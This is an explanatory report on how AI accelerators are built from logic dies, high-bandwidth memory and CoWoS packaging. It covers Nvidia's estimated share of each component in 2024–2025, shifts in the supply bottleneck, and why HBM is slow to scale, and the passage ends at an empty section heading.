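# Nvidia's hold on the AI chip supply chain, and whether AI developers can keep pace with the newest memory and packaging

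## What parts does an AI chip need, and who makes them?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for training and running AI models. Nvidia, an American company, sells more of these chips than anyone else. It designs them and pays other firms to manufacture them. Every leading AI chip combines a logic die, the silicon that does the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stores the model's data nearby and delivers it very fast. Advanced packaging joins the two. Only a handful of companies can supply the dies, memory or packaging, and Nvidia takes the largest share of the memory and packaging.

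The supply of AI chips has been tight for about two years. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory then took its place. There are not enough chips for everyone, so some buyers have to wait. Whether and when a company gets the newest hardware may affect the AI models it can build and the number of people it can serve.

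### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs the B300, a chip in its Blackwell Ultra generation, but it is a "fabless" company, meaning that it owns no chip factories. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026, Nvidia said that about 31,000 of its 42,000 employees worked in research and development and that its strategy was to use outside suppliers for wafers, assembly, testing and packaging.

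The design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. TSMC of Taiwan, the largest foundry, prints many copies of the logic die onto a wafer, a disc of silicon. The industry measures factory capacity in wafers. The B300 needs two logic dies, each about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Together they have 208 billion transistors, and a very fast link between them lets software treat them as one processor. Nvidia's annual report also lists Samsung as a foundry, but TSMC makes the logic dies for both the Blackwell generation and its predecessor, Hopper.

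Three other companies make the memory, HBM, for Nvidia: SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. They make it by stacking dies of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. Each stack sits right next to the logic die instead of on a separate module some distance away. A B300 has eight stacks of twelve dies, so 96 memory dies serve two logic dies. The stacks hold 288 gigabytes (GB) in total, according to Nvidia's technical description of the chip. The B300 uses the HBM3E generation of memory, while the newest chips use the next generation, HBM4.

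TSMC then joins the logic dies and HBM stacks using a process called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, or CoWoS. It places them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that contains only wiring. The wires are short and densely packed, so a lot of data can move between memory and logic at once. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space, so a chip designer with plenty of logic dies and memory still cannot finish its chips without enough CoWoS capacity.

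Few customers can use a bare chip, so contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test the final products. The larger format is a liquid-cooled rack of 36 boards, each with two B300-class chips and one general-purpose processor. The rack's 72 AI chips exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection. The smaller format is a server with eight chips. For Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, Nvidia names Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro, Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and Wiwynn among the companies preparing systems and data centres.

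Three kinds of company own most racks. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The third kind is AI developers that install their own systems, though many developers rent most of what they use.

Making an AI chip takes months. In modelling 2025 chips, Epoch AI assumes that the logic dies are made roughly 16 weeks before a chip ships and packaged using CoWoS roughly 8 weeks before, though it treats each lag as a range. Packaging also requires the HBM, so Nvidia must buy it at least 8 weeks before the chip ships. If the same lags held for a chip that shipped on 1 October 2026, its logic dies would have been made around mid-June and packaged in early August. These estimates cover only the chip, not the time needed to build a rack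 and get it running.

Chips that shipped in calendar 2025 used logic wafers from about September 2024 to August 2025, so Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* assigns demand to the quarter in which the parts go into production, not the quarter in which the chip is sold. Because of this lag, a memory shortage in spring can reduce shipments of finished systems in late summer or autumn.

A new generation takes time to displace the old one, even after it ships. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin rack had shipped, and reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion of that in its first quarter on sale. Other products brought in more than four-fifths of the data-centre revenue.

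### Why memory speed matters

Memory matters so much to an AI chip because of how language models write. A model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For every token, the chip has to work through the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The weights are far too large to stay on the logic die, so the chip keeps them in HBM and fetches them again for each token. Many models use only some of their weights for any given token. These are called the active weights, and one trip through them is called a pass.

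If the chip is serving a single request, it fetches each weight, uses it once and moves on. As *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the arithmetic units then stand idle for much of the time. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data that the chip can read from its memory each second, sets a ceiling:

passes per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the active weights

Suppose a model has 100 GB of active weights. Nvidia's H200, a Hopper-generation chip, has 141 GB of memory and reads 4.8 terabytes (4,800 GB) per second, according to both Nvidia and the research firm SemiAnalysis's page *NVIDIA H200 SXM*. That allows at most 48 passes through the weights per second. For the B300, Nvidia and SemiAnalysis's *NVIDIA B300* both give 8 terabytes per second, which allows at most 80 passes. Nvidia's datasheet for its eight-chip B300 server gives a slightly lower figure of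 62 terabytes per second for the whole machine, or 7.75 per chip, which would reduce the maximum to 77 or 78.

*Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) lists a bandwidth of roughly 20 terabytes per second for Rubin, the AI chip in the Vera Rubin systems, so the same calculation gives about 200 passes. A single H100, the H200's predecessor, cannot run the example because its memory holds only 80 GB. Large models usually need several chips. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, has 670 GB of weights according to *BOOST* (2026), so holding it would take at least three B300s. The chips read their portions of the weights at the same time, so their bandwidths add up, though they lose some time exchanging results.

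Weights are not the only thing that the chip must read. It also keeps a record of the text so far, the key-value cache, and consults it for every new token. Ali and colleagues give a fuller version of the limit:

time per token ≥ the larger of (W + K) ÷ BW and 2NB ÷ F

Here W is the size of the active weights, K is the size of the cache, and BW is the memory bandwidth. N is the number of active weights, B is the number of requests the chip serves together, and F is its peak arithmetic speed. The factor of 2 appears because each weight requires one multiplication and one addition. With one request, the memory term is much larger than the arithmetic term, and a long text increases it further. Ali and colleagues put the cache at about 20 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model with 128,000 tokens of text. Adding 20 GB to the 100 GB of weights lowers the ceilings to 40 passes on the H200 and 67 on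 the B300. For a small model, the cache can take up more memory than the weights. *PackKV* (2025) gives the example of a 7-billion-parameter model with 14 GB of weights and, at 100,000 tokens, 50 GB of cache.

These are ceilings, and real systems can fall well short of them. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia chips, one request at a time. With one of these models and a short text, the H100 reached only 27% of its peak bandwidth, while the L4, which has less than a tenth of the H100's bandwidth, reached 81%. Part of the H100's shortfall came from delays in launching the many small operations in each pass. When Chen recorded the launches once and replayed them as a block, the H100 ran 1.26 times as fast but still reached only about a third of its peak bandwidth. A 100 GB model spends much longer reading on each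 pass, so such delays should presumably slow it proportionally less. Still, a buyer who moves from an H200 to a B300 may not get the full gain from 48 to 80.

### What changes when many people are served at once

Commercial services rarely run one request at a time. They group requests into a batch, and the chip reads the weights once for the whole group. In the simplest case, an H200 with our 100 GB model would still make at most 48 passes per second, but each pass would yield a token for every request in the batch. Ten requests would get up to 480 tokens per second between them, with no one waiting longer. (The saving is smaller at first for models that use only some of their weights per token, since different requests may need different weights.)

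On an H200 with one byte per weight, each extra request slows the others down once the batch reaches about 200 requests, because the arithmetic then takes as long as reading the weights. Usually the memory fills up before the batch gets that large. *Cache-Resident LLM Inference in GB-Scale Last-Level Caches* (2026) points out that requests can share the weights, but each has its own cache, and the chip must read every cache. *SLIM* (2026) identifies memory capacity as the final limit on batch size for the same reason.

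The B300's extra memory therefore matters as much as its extra speed. The table assumes that all of the model's weights are active and each request needs 1 GB of cache, the figure *BOOST* gives for DeepSeek R1 with 32,000 tokens of text. It uses the 268 GB that SemiAnalysis lists as usable on a B300, and its speeds are all upper limits.

| Model with 100 GB of weights | H200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
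| One request, cache ignored: passes per second | 48 | 80 |
| One request with 20 GB of cache: passes per second | 40 | 67 |
| Requests that fit in memory at 1 GB of cache each | 41 | 168 |
| Passes per second with memory full | 34 | 30 |
| Tokens per second for all requests together | about 1,400 | about 5,000 |

The B300 is at most 1.7 times as fast as the H200 when handling a single request. When both chips' memory is full, the B300 produces about 3.6 times as much text, but each user receives it slightly more slowly.

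An operator can choose a batch size between these extremes. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, models the choice as a trade-off in which larger batches lower the cost per token but slow the output each user sees. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a measurement in which costs fell by a factor of 2.6 when the operator increased simultaneous requests from 8 to 48.

Batching does less for AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. Ali and colleagues argue that each step must wait for the one before, so a bigger batch lets the operator run more agents but does not finish any one agent's task sooner. To speed up a single task, the operator needs faster memory or a model with less data for the chip to read. When the chip reads a prompt, it can process all the tokens together and use each weight many times, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit, as it is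 in much of training.

### Two markets that are easy to confuse

News about AI hardware often fails to distinguish between two kinds of purchase. Chip designers buy components, including wafers and packaging from TSMC and HBM from the three memory makers. The main American buyers are Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Cloud companies and AI developers buy finished systems from Nvidia or from the firms that build its racks and servers. A report that Nvidia has bought most of next year's HBM is about components. The purchase affects how many systems Nvidia and its rivals can make, but it doesn't determine which developers will run them.

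Google and Amazon buy HBM and packaging for custom chips, which they design mainly for their own use, and they also buy Nvidia's systems for their clouds. When memory is short, they compete for it with Nvidia, which is also their supplier.

Nvidia's sales figures also have to be read carefully, because the firm that pays Nvidia is often not the firm that uses the chips. In the quarter that ended on 26 April 2026, three direct customers accounted for 21%, 17% and 16% of Nvidia's revenue. Direct customers include cloud companies and AI developers, but also distributors and system builders that resell the hardware. For fiscal 2026, Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

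An AI developer can be among the largest users of Nvidia's chips without buying any from Nvidia, because it can rent them through cloud services. In its report for the April quarter, Nvidia said that one unnamed "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers.

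## How much of the scarce supply does Nvidia take, and which part runs out first?

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, and the memory makers report HBM revenue only irregularly, so outsiders have to estimate how much of each goes to Nvidia. Epoch AI has made these estimates for every quarter of 2024 and 2025. Its explorer covers AI chips from four American designers: Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

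### Working back from revenue

Companies report revenue but rarely the number of chips they sell. Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips are sold each quarter by dividing AI chip revenue by estimated prices, accounting for the mix of models. For Google's TPUs, it uses the revenue of Broadcom, Google's partner in producing them.

Sales figures miss chips that a company has made but not yet sold. Nvidia ended fiscal 2026 with $21.4 billion of inventory, valued at production cost under accounting rules. Epoch AI estimates the number of unsold AI chips by taking the portion of inventory that probably belongs to them and dividing it by the estimated cost of making one, about $3,480 for an H200. It tested this method on the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for China. After the United States restricted exports in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20s. At Epoch AI's estimated cost per chip,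 that works out to 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range that other reports had given.

The next step converts chips into components. For packaging, the formula is:

CoWoS wafers = packages ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

A package is one finished unit of logic dies and memory, and the packaging yield is the fraction of packages that work. The formulas for logic and memory also include the packaging yield, because when a package fails, its good dies and HBM stacks are usually lost too.

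Epoch AI then divides each designer's demand by total supply. It estimates the supply of logic wafers from TSMC's revenue for each manufacturing process. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers, the most advanced TSMC process in the study. At $20,000 per wafer, that is about 400,000 wafers, or about 445,000 worldwide if TSMC has 90% of the market. For packaging, Epoch AI estimates capacity by drawing a straight line between analysts' year-end figures. For HBM, it calculates the size of the market in dollars by dividing a memory maker's HBM revenue by that maker's estimated market share.

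Nearly all these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI gives each one a range and runs the calculation 10,000 times, drawing new values each time. It reports the median and the range that contains 90% of the results.

In this invented example, a designer needs 6 million packages, 16 fit on a wafer and 95% of them work. The designer then needs 6,000,000 ÷ (16 × 0.95), or about 395,000 wafers. If the world's supply is 600,000 wafers, the designer takes 66% of it. The table changes one assumption at a time to show which inputs matter most.

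| Assumption changed | Wafers needed | Share of supply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 395,000 | 66% |
| Yield of 98% | 383,000 | 64% |
| Yield of 90% | 417,000 | 69% |
| 18 packages per wafer | 351,000 | 58% |
| 14 packages per wafer | 451,000 | 75% |
| 5 million packages | 329,000 | 55% |
| Supply of 640,000 wafers | 395,000 | 62% |

Yield has little effect on the designer's share and little room to improve. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, put it above 98% in May. Package size matters more. If a new chip is so large that only 14 packages fit on a wafer instead of 16, the designer's share rises by nine percentage points for the same number of chips.

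### Nvidia's share of each component

In an analysis of 2025 as a whole, Epoch AI found that the four designers used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. The later explorer gives slightly lower totals and separates out Nvidia:

| Component | Nvidia, 2024 | Nvidia, 2025 | All four designers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM, by value | 45.6% | 69.3% | about 90% |
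| CoWoS packaging | 53.4% | 58.5% | about 87% |
| Advanced logic wafers | 5.4% | 7.4% | about 10% |

Nvidia already took more than half of the packaging in 2024, and its share grew only modestly. Its share of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) grew much faster, from roughly 45% in the first quarter of 2024 to over 75% in the last quarter of 2025. The HBM market about doubled, from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, while Nvidia's consumption nearly tripled, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion.

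Much of this growth came from putting more memory on each chip. A B300 has 3.6 times as much HBM as an H100.

The HBM figures are shares of spending. Nvidia's share of the gigabytes is probably somewhat smaller, because it buys a lot of the newest HBM, and newer generations generally cost more per gigabyte.

Nvidia's share of components can also differ from its share of working AI systems, because Epoch AI counts the parts in every chip Nvidia made, including chips that nobody was using. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, many of them apparently intended for China. Making those chips had used up memory and packaging months earlier.

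### Why Epoch AI has two figures for packaging

When it launched the explorer, Epoch AI wrote that the four designers still took roughly 80–85% of CoWoS supply, which seems to contradict its figure of over 90% for 2025. Part of the difference is that the lower figure describes the quarters after the packaging shortage had eased. The four designers used 99% in the first quarter of 2025, which raises the explorer's average for the year to about 87%.

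The rest seems to come mainly from the estimate of supply. The explorer counts packaging capacity in calendar 2025. It attributes 377,000 wafers, or about 59% of the total, to Nvidia, which implies a supply of about 640,000. The earlier analysis counts capacity from about November 2024 to November 2025, when TSMC would have packaged the chips sold in 2025. Capacity was growing quickly, so this earlier window contains only 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. The four designers' 87% share of 640,000 wafers is about 557,000, which is 93% of 600,000, a supply within the earlier window's range.

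Epoch AI has not published this reconciliation, and its two models differ in other ways. Epoch assumes in the earlier model that half of the unfinished chips in Nvidia's inventory had reached packaging, and in the explorer that 70% had, which on its own would raise the explorer's figure. The supply estimate also explains most of the gap for logic, because it is 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers in the earlier analysis and about 3.8 million in the explorer. The same number of AI chips uses 12% of the smaller supply and 10 or 11% of the larger.

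### How reliable the estimates are

An error in the number of chips affects all three shares. Companies report revenue for whole divisions, so Epoch AI has to guess how much came from each chip model, which is especially hard when two generations are on sale together. The ranges are wide enough that the four designers used more HBM than the world produced in about 5% of the simulations for 2025, though this almost never happened for packaging. Individual quarters are less certain than full years because the result depends on when Epoch AI assumes Nvidia built up its stock.

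Google's and Amazon's component use is harder to estimate than Nvidia's because outside partners hold their unfinished chips, so the inventory does not appear in their own accounts. Epoch AI instead estimated their use in late 2025 from the number of chips it projected they would ship in early 2026. For Google, its central projection was 441,000 TPUs, with a range from 261,000 to 628,000. Epoch AI did not count any HBM that the two companies had stockpiled, so it probably underestimated their use. Counting those stockpiles would raise the four designers' combined share but leave Nvidia's share unchanged.

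Epoch AI does not track Huawei, Meta, Microsoft, Tesla or several smaller designers. It groups their purchases under "Other", along with unused capacity and any errors in the model. When the four designers it tracks take 85% of the packaging, the remaining 15% is not necessarily available, because Meta's chips, for example, may be using some of it.

Other firms' estimates are mostly close to Epoch AI's. TrendForce, a market research firm, puts Nvidia's share of HBM spending in 2025 at 68%, and Epoch AI puts it at 69%. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and Epoch AI estimated 187,000. The two differ more on Google's wafers for 2025. JP Morgan's estimate is 96,000, listed under Broadcom's name, and Epoch AI's is 81,000. JP Morgan's figure may include chips that Broadcom produced for other customers, such as Meta. Some of the agreement is weaker evidence than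 it seems, because SemiWiki, a semiconductor website, supplied both capacity figures used in the model and market shares used to check it.

Even with these doubts, the gap between 7% for logic and 59% for another component is too large to be explained by any plausible error.

### Memory takes most of the money

The four designers spent $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Nearly two-thirds of the increase went to HBM.

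| Spending by the four designers | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion |
| CoWoS packaging | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Logic dies | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Other parts of the chip | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion |

Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, memory's share of the total rose from 52% to 63%, while packaging fell from 19% to 15% and logic stayed at 13 or 14%. Epoch AI tested how much errors in its cost estimates could change these shares. If only the memory estimate is wrong, memory's share could have been 48–56% at the start and 60–67% at the end. If every estimate is wrong in the least favourable direction, the ranges widen to 42–62% and 54–73%. The wider ranges overlap, but the rise would disappear only if several estimates were badly wrong at once.

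Nvidia accounted for $13.4 billion of the $17.4 billion that the four designers spent in the last quarter of 2025. These sums exclude networking, cooling, power supply and buildings.

Epoch AI predicted in *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026) that memory would probably take an even larger share of component costs in 2026. Rising prices were already affecting the companies that buy finished systems. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its $190 billion in planned capital spending for fiscal 2026 to higher component prices, and Meta raised its spending range by $10 billion for the same reason. Both figures cover components in general, not only HBM.

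### Packaging ran short first, then memory

The scarcest part limits how many chips a designer can make. For the B300, with its two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, the limit is:

B300s ≤ the smallest of (logic dies ÷ 2), (HBM stacks ÷ 8) and (packages)

With 10 million logic dies, 32 million memory stacks and packaging capacity for 6 million chips, Nvidia could make 4 million chips before memory ran out. More packaging capacity would not raise that total. If the memory makers supplied 48 million stacks instead, Nvidia could make 5 million chips before logic dies ran out.

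The real market has behaved similarly. Packaging was the limit in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used 98% and then 99% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. TSMC nearly doubled that capacity over the following year, and the designers' share fell to between 83% and 86%. Some of the relief did not reach Nvidia's newest chips. In mid-2025, stocks built up for an older version of CoWoS, while the version that Blackwell needs remained in short supply.

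Memory became the bottleneck during 2025, though American demand had little to do with it at first. In the last quarter of 2024, buyers other than the four designers took about $2.65 billion of a $7.5 billion HBM market. Many of them were Chinese companies stockpiling before American export controls took effect. Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks in December, worth around $1.4 billion.

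In the next quarter these other buyers took only about $0.94 billion, and the four designers' share rose from about 65% to 85%, although the designers' own consumption grew by only about 15%. If the other buyers had kept their purchases constant, the designers' share would have been about 68%.

After that, the American companies' own demand tightened the market. By the last quarter of 2025, the four designers were taking 97% of HBM supply, worth about $10.9 billion and nearly twice what they had used at the start of the year. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

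Extra logic wafers were easier to get than extra HBM or CoWoS capacity in these two years. Phones, PCs and networking equipment use the same processes, and Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four AI chip designers combined. An AI chip designer that needed more wafers could outbid a phone company. HBM and CoWoS had few other customers to outbid, so designers had to wait for new capacity.

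### 3-nanometre wafers tighten in 2026

This changed as AI chips moved to the 3-nanometre process. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use an older process from the 5-nanometre family, but its Rubin chips use 3-nanometre wafers, as do Google's recent TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis article from March 2026, called wafer production the dominant bottleneck, ahead of memory (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026). It estimated that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

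Chiam and colleagues count only the 3-nanometre process, while Epoch AI also includes the larger 5-nanometre family. Chiam and colleagues also count the general-purpose processors and networking chips in AI systems, which Epoch AI leaves out. Because of these differences, their percentages do not show that AI's share of advanced logic has increased fivefold from Epoch AI's 12%.

TSMC cannot expand quickly because it has run out of cleanroom space, the dust-free factory floor where the machines stand. Chiam and colleagues expected it to run its 3-nanometre lines at more than 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of 2026. According to *台积电法说会*, 张's account of TSMC's October earnings call, a second plant in Arizona will not start production until the third quarter of 2027, and an additional one in Tainan, Taiwan, will follow in the first half of 2028.

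Until then, most of the extra wafers for AI have to come from other customers. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 could make about 0.7 million more Rubin chips, or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7. Expensive memory could free up those wafers by raising phone prices and reducing demand. But the additional AI chips would also need packaging and HBM, which was already scarce.

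Other analysts still regard memory as the main limit. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity*, a summary of research by the consultancy Cortex Advisory, argues that the bottleneck moved from packaging to the allocation of HBM in the first half of 2026. Both views can be right if some chip designers are short of wafers and others are short of memory. In April, TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) described such a difference between Nvidia, which had reserved wafers, packaging and memory early, and Google, whose growth suffered because it had secured some critical components too late.

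There is less agreement about packaging. Chiam and colleagues thought that it was easing. In June, TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) relayed a forecast that the shortfall would halve by the end of the year. The forecast came from unnamed institutional investors through a Taiwanese newspaper, although TechSoda presents it as TrendForce's own tracking. A month later, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, still called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight", according to Wang's *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (2026). Wei was answering a question about competition from Intel and had some reason to stress strong demand. But in September, Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) also reported shortages of both packaging and advanced wafers. Packaging may still be scarce but no longer the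 worst shortage. TSMC has little reason to build more packaging capacity than its wafer supply can fill.

In October TSMC said it expected supply to be even tighter in 2027, according to 박 (2026) in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*. But 郑 (2026) reported in *台积电季度净利润创新高* that Wei said on the same earnings call that it was impossible to tell whether the gap between supply and demand would grow or shrink, because customers kept raising their forecasts while TSMC expanded.

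### Nvidia's share after 2025

Epoch AI's estimates stop at the end of 2025. For later years there are only reported bookings and forecasts, which are weaker evidence than estimates of actual use. *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27* (Chen and Chen) reported that Nvidia had reserved most of TSMC's packaging for 2026 and 2027. Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia's share to fall in 2027 as AMD needs more packaging for processors that run AI agents, according to *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026).

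Nvidia could get more chips even if its share fell. TrendForce cited investors who expected TSMC's CoWoS capacity to reach about 1.3 million units, presumably wafers, in 2026. Half of that would be 650,000 wafers, about 70% more than Epoch AI's estimate of what Nvidia used in 2025, when its share was 59%.

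## Why is it slow to make more high-bandwidth memory?

Memory makers have expanded much more slowly than TSMC did in packaging. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites figures from Counterpoint, a market research firm, that put DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at 369% above a year earlier, while shipments had grown by only about 4%. On average, then, buyers were paying about four and a half times as much for the same amount of memory. These figures cover all DRAM, but HBM starts out in the same factories as the rest and then goes through several more steps.

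### From wafer to stack

The maker first builds memory cells on a silicon wafer, as it would for any DRAM. It also etches thousands of narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with copper to form through-silicon vias, the vertical wires that carry data up and down the stack. It then glues the wafer to a carrier and grinds down the back until the copper shows, thinning the silicon from about three-quarters of a millimetre to a few hundredths. The silicon has to be this thin because twelve dies, and everything between them, must fit into less than a millimetre.

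Silicon this thin warps and cracks easily. The maker tests the dies, cuts up the wafer and stacks the good dies, joining them with tiny solder bumps. SK hynix melts all the joints in a stack at once and then fills the gaps with resin, while Samsung and Micron use heat to press each die onto a layer of film. The base die, at the bottom of the stack, handles the traffic between the stack and the logic die. The maker tests the whole stack again, hot and at full speed, before sending it for packaging. In March 2024 TrendForce estimated that HBM takes one and a half to two months longer to make than DDR5, the standard memory of recent PCs and servers.

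### How failures add up

A stack works only if every layer works, so small failure rates compound:

stack yield = (success rate per layer)^(number of layers)

| Success rate per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |

When a stack fails, its good dies are usually lost too. If each layer has a 99% chance of being added successfully, the maker uses about 13.5 dies for every good 12-layer stack. Testing dies before stacking them matters a great deal. If the maker stacked untested dies and 5% of them were faulty, only 54% of the 12-layer stacks would work. These estimates are somewhat pessimistic, because HBM contains spare connections and memory cells that can replace faulty ones.

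Memory makers do not publish their yields. SK hynix told investors in October that its HBM4 yield was higher than planned and that it had raised its target, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*.

Taller stacks are also harder to cool. Heat from the base die and the lower layers has to escape through the silicon above them, and DRAM loses its data faster when it is hot. *HBM4 battle shifts to cooling as hybrid bonding slips* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who said heat would determine which maker wins the next round of high-capacity HBM. Hybrid bonding should help because it joins copper directly to copper, without solder bumps, but its introduction has been delayed.

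### HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity

Micron told investors in March 2024 that HBM3E took about three times as many wafers as DDR5 to produce the same number of bits, and that the ratio for HBM4 would be higher. An HBM die needs extra area for its vias and wide interface, and more of the finished product fails. TrendForce estimated that month that HBM dies were 35–45% larger than equivalent DDR5 dies and that their yield was 20–30% lower. Those two effects alone give a ratio of only about 1.7 to 2.1. Micron's figure probably deserves more weight because the company has its own production data, but it is a round number and Micron has a commercial interest in HBM.

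Suppose a factory makes 100,000 wafers of DDR5 a month and switches 12,000 of them to HBM. At Micron's ratio, it loses 12% of its DDR5 and gains a third as many bits of HBM, so its total output of bits falls by 8%. This is probably one reason the industry's shipments barely grew in a year when it was investing heavily.

Switching wafers to HBM also has to be profitable. If a wafer yields a third as many bits of HBM as of ordinary DRAM, each bit must sell for three times as much to bring in the same revenue. On Micron's earnings call of 30 September 2026, its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said that steep HBM price rises for 2027 had narrowed the gap between the gross margins of HBM and ordinary DRAM, which implies that HBM had been less profitable. With ordinary DRAM this expensive, a memory maker gives up a lot of profit when it moves wafers to HBM.

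### What changes from HBM3E to HBM4

HBM4 doubles the width of the interface to 2,048 bits and the number of channels, which work independently of each other, to 32, as Sean (2026), in *HBM3E vs HBM4*, explains. A stack's bandwidth in gigabytes per second is:

bandwidth = interface width × speed per wire ÷ 8

The B300's eight stacks deliver 8 terabytes per second, or 1 terabyte per second each, so each of a stack's 1,024 data wires carries about 8 gigabits per second. Rubin also has eight stacks, but each has twice as many wires. Together they deliver roughly 20 terabytes per second, so each wire carries about 10 gigabits per second. Most of the gain therefore comes from the additional wires, and the rest from running each wire about 25% faster.

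| | HBM3E | HBM4 | HBM4E (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface width | 1,024 bits | 2,048 bits | 2,048 bits |
| Speed per wire | about 8 gigabits per second in the B300 | about 10 in Rubin | above 13, Samsung's target in 2025 |
| Layers | 8 or 12 | up to 16 in the standard, 12 in the first Rubin chips | 8 to 16 |
| Capacity per stack | 24 or 36 GB | 36 GB with 12 layers, up to 64 GB in the standard | 32 to 64 GB with 4 GB dies |
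| Base die | each maker's own DRAM process | TSMC for SK hynix, Samsung's own 4-nanometre process, Micron's own DRAM process | Micron also moves to TSMC |

Each memory maker used to produce its own base die, which was a simple part. For HBM4, SK hynix and Samsung use the processes that foundries use for logic chips. This allows faster and more efficient circuits, but SK hynix now depends on TSMC for part of every stack. Samsung, which has its own foundry, said in October that its base die had reached the best yield the foundry had ever achieved so early in production, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*.

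HBM4E will not ease the shortage of wafers. Samsung told investors that HBM4E and its successor, HBM5, have larger dies and need more metal wiring steps, both of which limit supply. SK hynix finished delivering HBM4E samples in the second quarter of 2026, and Nvidia had Samsung's samples by June, according to Tech Times' *Samsung Pursues Nvidia HBM4E Supply and LP40 Foundry Work After Seoul Bilateral* (2026). Samsung plans to start mass production of HBM4E in the first half of 2027 and increase it in the second half.

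### Nvidia turns to shorter stacks

In June 2026 the industry still seemed to be heading for taller stacks. The Next Web's *Nvidia locks in SK Hynix for the AI memory race* reported that Nvidia had asked for 16 layers as early as the end of the year. By August Nvidia reportedly wanted Samsung and SK hynix to supply more of the shorter, 8-layer HBM4 stacks for Vera Rubin, to give it more flexibility in balancing heat, packaging yield and memory supply (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*). The two memory makers aim to ship 8-layer HBM4 in volume from the second quarter of 2027, according to Wang's *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia* (2026).

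*需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that SK hynix explained that customers wanted more stacks from the same amount of memory. With 960 good dies, a maker can build either 80 twelve-layer stacks, enough for 10 Rubin chips, or 120 eight-layer stacks, enough for 15. The eight-layer stacks also have a better yield, because fewer layers can fail.

Each of those 15 chips could keep its full bandwidth, since a short stack has as many data wires as a tall one, but would hold only 192 GB instead of 288 GB. With a model that has 100 GB of weights and needs 1 GB of cache per request, each chip could serve about 92 requests at once instead of 188. The 15 chips would also need 50% more packaging and logic dies than the 10, so Nvidia gains only if it can get more of both. 董 mentions press reports that Nvidia has also lowered its bandwidth target for HBM4 to ease supply.

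HBM4E could restore most of the capacity lost by stacking 8 layers instead of 12. Each die holds 4 GB instead of 3 GB, so an 8-layer stack holds 32 GB, compared with 36 GB for a 12-layer HBM4 stack.

### Qualification, and how it delayed Samsung

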